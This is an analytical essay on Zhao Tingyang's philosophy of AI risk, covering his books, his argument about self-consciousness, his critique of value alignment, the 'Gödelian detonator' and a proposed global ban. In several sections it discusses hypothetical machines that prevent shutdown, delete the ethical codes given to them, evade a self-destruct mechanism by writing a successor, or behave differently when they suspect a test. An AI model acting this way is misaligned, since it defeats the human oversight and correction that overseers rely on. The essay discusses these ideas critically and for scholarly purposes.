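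Zhao's chapter comes first in the Chinese book. Its title means "The Infinite Progress of Technology May Be an Untrustworthy Gamble", and it covers gene editing as well as artificial intelligence. The chapter follows the institute's questions closely, starting with what a human being is, then discussing social change, whether machines should have values, and then Chinese philosophy.

Springer published the English volume in 2021 as a free download. According to the contents list in *New Book*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, it omits nine of the Chinese volume's seventeen chapters, including those by Chen Xiaoping and Zeng Yi. English readers therefore miss much of the scientists' side of the exchange. The English volume adds a chapter by the American philosopher Roger Ames and moves Zhao's chapter, now called "The Uncertain Gamble of Infinite Technological Progress",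 from first place to last (pp. 151–166).

Zhao's interest in artificial intelligence began before his involvement with Berggruen. "The Forking of Intelligence" came out more than a year before the China centre existed, and *Four Bifurcations* also predates his 2018–19 fellowship.

The institute's influence on the April 2018 essay is harder to judge. The essay also came before the fellowship, but it followed the December 2017 meeting, where Zhao had tried out some of the same points. The invitation may have prompted him to write the essay, or he may have been invited because he was already working on it. Berggruen's influence is much clearer in the "Gamble" chapter, where Zhao answers questions the institute chose. The institute also gave him a regular audience of scientists and a way to get his work into English.

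### The 2022 book

The Commercial Press in Beijing published Zhao's 人工智能的神话或悲歌, a 155-page hardcover with ten chapters, in 2022. In a review titled *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou explains that the "myth" is the arrival of a super artificial intelligence, one that outperforms general artificial intelligence and is conscious of itself. The "elegy" is for the humans whose place in the world such a machine would upset.

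The opening chapters draw on work Zhao had already published. Chapter 1 presents artificial intelligence as a possible threat to human existence. Chapter 2 covers safety conditions, a self-destruct mechanism and the tianxia system, all of which Ding had highlighted in his summary of the April 2018 essay. Chapter 3 is about machine self-consciousness, and Zhou's account of the chapter closely matches the abstract of the January 2019 article.

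OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, too late for Zhao to take it into account in the book. The 178-page English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao 2027), is divided at that date, with six chapters under "Before ChatGPT" and three under "The ChatGPT Era". Routledge describes it as the English version of the 2022 book and translates the earlier title as *The Myth or Dirge of Artificial Intelligence*. The table gives each chapter's probable source, inferred from titles and subjects.

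| Chapter in the English edition | Probable earlier version |
|---|---|
| 1. An Ontological Problem of Anti-Existence | Chapter 1 of the 2022 book |
| 2. Near-term Concerns and Long-term Considerations | April 2018 essay; chapter 2 of the 2022 book |
| 3. How Could AI Self-Consciousness Be Possible? | January 2019 article; chapter 3 of the 2022 book |
| 4. A Human Problem or an Artificial Intelligence Problem? | "Gamble" chapter of 2020 |
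| 5. The Legitimate Limits of the Future | A later chapter of the 2022 book |
| 6. Good Things Can Be More Deadly Than Bad Things | A later chapter of the 2022 book |
| 7. The Epistemological Problems AI Returns to Humanity | Unknown |
| 8. The Self-reflexivity of Consciousness | Unknown |
| 9. Imagining a New Enlightenment | Unknown |

The fourth chapter is subtitled "Response to the Berggruen Institute's Questions about Artificial Intelligence", so it is probably linked to the "Gamble" chapter, though Zhao may have answered the questions more than once. No title contains the word "forking", so the 2016 essay was either renamed or not included.

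If the first part comes entirely from the Chinese book, Zhao cut ten chapters to six by dropping or merging some. He then added the three chapters from the ChatGPT era. Routledge does not give their Chinese titles or say where they first appeared, so their exact dates are uncertain. Judging by their titles, they seem to move away from safety and politics towards knowledge and consciousness. The full title of chapter 8 ends with "Knower and Maker", which recalls a 2010 paper in which Zhao proposed moving from *cogito*, "I think", to *facio*, "I make". Chapter 9 is about "verb-based thinking" and an "infinite library".

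The new title drops both the myth and the dirge. "Bi-subjectivities" presumably refers to two kinds of thinking subject, one human and one artificial.

Routledge gives the book a copyright date of 2027 but no day of release. Academic publishers often put the following year's date on books that come out in the autumn, so it may already be on sale. As of early December 2026, it is safest to treat it as forthcoming.

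## What Zhao argues about artificial intelligence

Zhao thinks the danger of artificial intelligence lies in self-consciousness, and that people can control any machine that lacks it, however capable the machine becomes. He bases this on a claim about the limits of computers. This view leads him to oppose giving machines human values and to call for a worldwide ban on machines that can reflect on themselves.

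### From computation to self-consciousness

Zhao classifies current AI systems as Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. It can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936.

Zhao argues that two kinds of question trap a Turing machine. One kind involves infinity. The machine can work out the ten-thousandth digit of pi, but if someone asks for the last digit it will go on calculating for ever, because there isn't one. The other kind involves self-reference, as in "This sentence is a lie", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. People can't solve such paradoxes either, but they can put them aside. They can also change the rules or invent new ones when the old rules fail, which Zhao thinks a Turing machine cannot do.

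Zhao thinks more computing power would not remove this limit. Many viruses, fish and reptiles have evolved to be nearly perfect at what they do without becoming a higher kind of being. He calls this kind of improvement a technological upgrade, and a change into a higher kind of being an existential upgrade. He expects that scientists would have to build an existential upgrade into a machine deliberately.

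For Zhao, the decisive change would be reflexivity, the ability to examine one's own rules and change them. In the 2019 article, he adds that a machine would be especially dangerous if it invented its own general-purpose language, equal in capacity to a human one. Such a language can describe itself, as English does in an English dictionary. Zhou explains that the machine could then use its language to reinterpret and rebuild every program system. Zhao calls the result a "super-Turing machine", meaning one that is conscious of itself and has free will. Computer scientists use the term differently, for a device that could compute things no Turing machine can.

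### Whether Turing and Gödel support the argument

The pi example doesn't support Zhao's argument. A program can answer the question without calculating any digits, by proving in a finite number of steps that pi is irrational and so has no last digit. Programmers also set time limits, which let a program abandon a hopeless task much as a person would. Turing proved that no single program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Programs can still decide many cases, and nobody has shown that people can decide all the others.

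Zhao also supports his argument with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel gave a number to every formula and proof in a formal system of arithmetic, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about proofs. He then built a sentence, called G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true and the system is incomplete. In Zhao's reading, mathematics did not reflect on itself until Gödel forced it to from outside. He argues by analogy that a Turing machine will not become self-aware unless somebody makes it so.

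The analogy is weak, because G is an ordinary formula in the language of the system and a simple program can construct it by following Gödel's method. Self-reference is also routine in computing, where a program can read its own code, write a changed version and run it. Zhao could reply that the processor's lowest-level rules stay the same throughout, but human neurons also obey fixed physical laws, and he does not conclude that people are incapable of reflection.

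A more modest claim still holds. Nobody knows how self-awareness arises in people, so nobody can say that faster computers will produce it or rule out that engineers will produce it by accident.

Zhao also uses the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He suggests that Turing may have equated language ability with the capacity for self-awareness. In 2020 Zhao wrote that a machine able to answer at the level of human thought would count as a thinking species. Turing himself offered the test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, and did not present it as a way to detect consciousness. Chatbots now converse fluently, but Zhao still does not consider them self-aware, so he has in effect stopped relying on the test.

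### Danger without consciousness

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that machines with very different goals would have some of the same reasons for action. A machine built only to make paperclips would have reason to acquire materials that people need and to prevent people from switching it off, since it would then make fewer paperclips. It would need a goal, an accurate picture of the world and the ability to plan, but it would not need to be conscious.

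A commentary in China Daily makes the related point that a superintelligence could turn even small differences between its goals and human values into a catastrophe. The commentary also assumes that a superintelligence would be conscious, but this point does not depend on that assumption.

Bostrom's account is more convincing here, because planning alone can explain the behaviour Zhao fears, such as a machine removing its own safeguards. The two views would be closer if Zhao used "self-consciousness" only for a machine's ability to represent and alter its own rules, which Bostrom's machine might well have. But Zhao also includes free will, so his theory does not identify a machine that plans well but lacks free will as a danger.

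### The objection to human values

Many AI researchers hope to make powerful systems safe through value alignment, which means making them act on human values and intentions. Zhao thinks this could make the systems more dangerous. He considers human beings the most dangerous creatures on earth, because desire gives them motives for doing harm and their values give them reasons to treat others as enemies. A machine that learned to be like humans could learn the same motives and reasons.

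Bertrand (2026), a commentator on China, quotes Zhao in *What's left for us after AI?* as saying that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". The closest known passage comes from a talk Zhao gave at Tsinghua University's Fangtang Forum in June 2025, which The Paper published on 4 July. In an English translation posted by nfultz (2026), a user of an online forum, Zhao says that alignment with human nature and values carries a risk of "human species suicide". Bertrand's phrase may be a freer translation of the same sentence, though Zhao could have used similar words elsewhere. Zhao also says in the talk that AI lacks the selfish genes of carbon-based life and is therefore closer than people are to the old Chinese ideal of a nature that is good from the start.

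Zhao had set out three difficulties with alignment in 2020:

- People hold conflicting values, so a machine that learned one set would oppose those who hold another.
- Machines with emotions and values could make human conflicts worse.
- A self-aware machine would put its own interests first and delete an ethical code that served only humans, much as people remove a computer virus.

Zhao concluded that if a super artificial intelligence appears, people should hope it has no emotions or values. He compared such a mind to Buddha nature and cited the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*, who stops being a threat to heaven only when he becomes a Buddha.

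The third difficulty does not fit well with the other two. If the machine would delete any values people gave it, those values could not make it dangerous for long. Zhao also has to explain why it would want to delete them. Bostrom argues that a machine normally has reason to keep its goals, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve them. Zhao assumes that the machine already wants freedom, which is the kind of preference he hopes it will lack.

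Liu (2023), a psychologist at Beijing Normal University, writes in *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"* that the basic reason for alignment is to keep a powerful AI from harming people. Liu considers this goal obviously important but says how to achieve it is still very unclear. Alignment can select from human values without copying everything people do. Someone who trains a system to be honest and accept correction is deliberately leaving out greed and cruelty.

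Leaving values out of AI may not be possible anyway. Zhao himself said in 2026 that AI currently draws entirely on human thought and information. A system that learns from human writing will pick up human attitudes whether or not anyone tries to align it, so developers have to decide which ones to encourage.

Other Chinese philosophers criticise alignment on different grounds. Xia (2025) argues that the main methods cannot capture complex human values because they lack common sense, and proposes that humans and machines should benefit and recognise each other. Sun and Wang (2026) warn of "reverse value alignment", in which machines shape human values. They recommend balancing two subjects, human and AI, which resembles the "dual subjects" in Zhao's recent work.

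### Nearer worries

None of the four near-term worries in the 2018 essay, which range from self-driving cars to weapons, depends on superintelligence. Zhao later played down one of them, unemployment, because earlier technological revolutions had created new jobs to replace the old ones. He worries more about people losing the experience of work, which he thinks entertainment cannot replace. If machines provided every service, people who no longer needed one another might also lose interest in one another. Weapons are the hardest of the four to reconcile with his main argument. In 2017 he called them the most dangerous threat from AI, yet an autonomous weapon can kill without being conscious. He would probably answer that the danger in that case comes from the people who use it.

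By 2020 Zhao was also worried about inequality. Some goods, such as status and power, are valuable only because few people have them, and he expected longer life and higher intelligence to become such goods. A small class of enhanced people might then hold power indefinitely, or the majority might revolt, preferring mutual destruction to permanent inferiority. He thought such wars could destroy humanity before any machine did. Bertrand quotes him warning similarly that "humanity may die of all the good things AI creates".

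### The safety conditions

In 2018, Zhao proposed three conditions for living safely with superintelligence. The first is almost unlimited energy, for example from highly efficient solar power, so that people and machines need not compete for it. This would remove one cause of conflict, but machines might still compete with people for land, minerals or control. Zhao's point about scarce goods suggests that rivalry would continue even with abundance.

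The second is a self-destruct mechanism, which Zhao calls the "Gödelian Program Detonator". If the AI tried to change or delete its own program, including the detonator, it would set off its own destruction. Zhao hopes to give the detonator a self-referential structure that even a reflective machine could not undo, arguing that Gödel proved every system has loopholes. But Gödel's theorem is about sentences that certain formal systems cannot prove, and it does not imply that any software is impossible to remove. A machine could also leave its own program alone and write a successor without a detonator.

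Zhao calls the detonator a "philosophical fancy" and admits that it might fail, because an AI could find a way around it that nobody foresaw. A disturbed AI might also destroy itself after people had come to depend on it, which would be a disaster for them. He therefore concludes that the only sure protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection.

Zhao justifies the ban with *shengsheng*, an idea from the *Book of Changes* about the continued flourishing of life. In his reading, people make things to secure a future, so nobody should develop a technology that could destroy humanity. This argument supports a ban only if the danger is real, and people who expect AI to prevent other disasters could appeal to the same principle.

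### Who would enforce a ban

The third condition is a tianxia system with global authority to limit dangerous technology. Zhao argues that choices that are rational for each person or country can be disastrous for all of them together, as when each fears falling behind in a race. He also thinks ethics has little force once capital, technology and political power have combined. He therefore wants a world constitution and institutions able to enforce it.

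Zhao does not name a body that would hold this power. His "smart democracy" would give committees of scholars a veto over what people vote for. Many of the best-qualified AI experts work for the companies that the committees would have to restrain. If governments chose the experts, the strongest governments, which have the most advanced AI, would probably have the most influence.

His standard of Confucian improvement adds a difficulty, because a change meets it only if every party gains. A country that leads in AI would give up an advantage by accepting a ban. It would gain overall only if the danger it escaped was worse than that loss, and its government might not believe that. Getting every government to agree could take a long time, and an authority that acted without agreement would need enough power to coerce the leading states.

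Zhao gave another reason for doubt in 2026, when he said that nobody can stop technologies that save people effort and give them pleasure. AI does both, so he is relying on a political system that does not yet exist to stop a technology he considers almost unstoppable.

### After ChatGPT

The Commercial Press published a revised edition of Zhao's 2022 book in 2026, under a new main title that means "When AI Thinks Independently". *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper for educated readers, then interviewed him. China Military Online published the text on 10 October under the title *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？*. When the interviewer asked whether AI was another case of crying wolf, Zhao replied that this time the wolf had really come. He called AI and the invention of language the two greatest changes in how human beings exist.

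Large language models had surprised him. Philosophers have long argued over how much knowledge comes from experience and how much from reason alone, and Zhao said that people like himself had underestimated experience. One person gathers too little of it and thinks too slowly to show what it can do. He named three mathematical ideas to explain the machines' success:

- The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of an object by the length of its shortest description. Zhao takes this as a model of how a machine "understands" something, by compressing it to its structure.
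- In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the present state, so a machine can predict without knowing the whole history.
- Bayes's rule revises a probability as new evidence comes in. A machine can make such revisions in enormous numbers, while a person learns from one mistake at a time.

This is more a helpful picture than an account of how engineers build language models. No program can compute Kolmogorov's measure in general, and training usually adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors without applying Bayes's rule directly. Zhao also said that AI cannot perform strict logical deduction. That claim is out of date, because AI systems now write proofs that proof-checking software accepts line by line.

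Zhao maintained that AI still lacks at least two abilities: reflexivity of thought and the ability to raise new questions or concepts. He regarded AI's poems and paintings as rearrangements of existing material, but added that most human thinking is like that too and that people have no right to laugh at the machines.

Safety researchers have recently found that some advanced models voice suspicion that they are being tested. A model that reasons about its own situation has some of what Zhao calls reflexivity, but the finding does not show that it is conscious or that it can examine and rewrite its basic rules. The finding does count against Zhao's confidence that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it.

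The evidence is more favorable to Zhao on new questions. In 2020 he predicted that AI would one day answer problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In the 2026 interview he said that AI had solved some mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve. He had said in advance that he would call such solutions computation, because people had already done the thinking that produced the problems. The solutions do not refute him, but they show how much a machine can achieve without meeting his standard for thought.

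Zhao no longer expects the worst outcome. He told *Guangming Daily* that AI would probably not exterminate humanity, because it would lose its richest source of ideas and be "bored to death". This argument again assumes that the machine has a human desire. A machine that never felt boredom would not have this reason to spare people. He now fears a world of two kinds of subject in which people survive but no longer shape the future. He raised a similar worry in 2020, when he wrote that even a benevolent superintelligence would deprive people of their sovereignty.

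His advice has become stricter, however. In 2020 he thought a multifunctional robot would simply be a new source of labour. He now recommends only specialised AI, for tasks such as mathematics or programming, and opposes both general AI and machines with reflexivity and creativity. He said people would become useless without these limits.

### Reception

In the review, Zhou welcomes the 2022 book as a fresh perspective and as evidence that Chinese philosophy can deal with modern technology. Zhou accepts the link between superintelligence and tianxia in theory and hopes it will work in practice too.

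Zhao is more alarmed than many of the Chinese philosophers Song describes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Many of them do not believe machines will surpass human intelligence. Daoist stories are full of immortals, so a digital being might seem to be one more kind of superior creature, and some scholars would accept AIs as companions or friends. Zhao shares these traditions but draws a darker conclusion from them. He agrees with another view Song reports, that the central problem may be human beings themselves. Despite the calmer mood among Chinese philosophers, Di Toro (2026), in *'The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool'*, considers the debate as intense in China as in the West.

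The most detailed criticism comes from the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, argues that the detonator would fail against a superintelligence. Yang would prefer a machine that took humanity as its highest purpose and shut itself down when people asked. This design would be safer if it worked, but the machine would have to hold a value that people gave it, and Zhao thinks the machine would delete that value.

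Yang also finds Zhao's term "existential upgrade" too mild for superintelligence, because an upgrade suggests continuity. He proposes "existential leap", after the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's idea of a leap of faith, and suggests that people may have to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. Zhao's safety conditions would make such trust unnecessary. People who could not check a machine's goals would also have no reason to trust it comparable to Abraham's existing belief in the God who commanded him.
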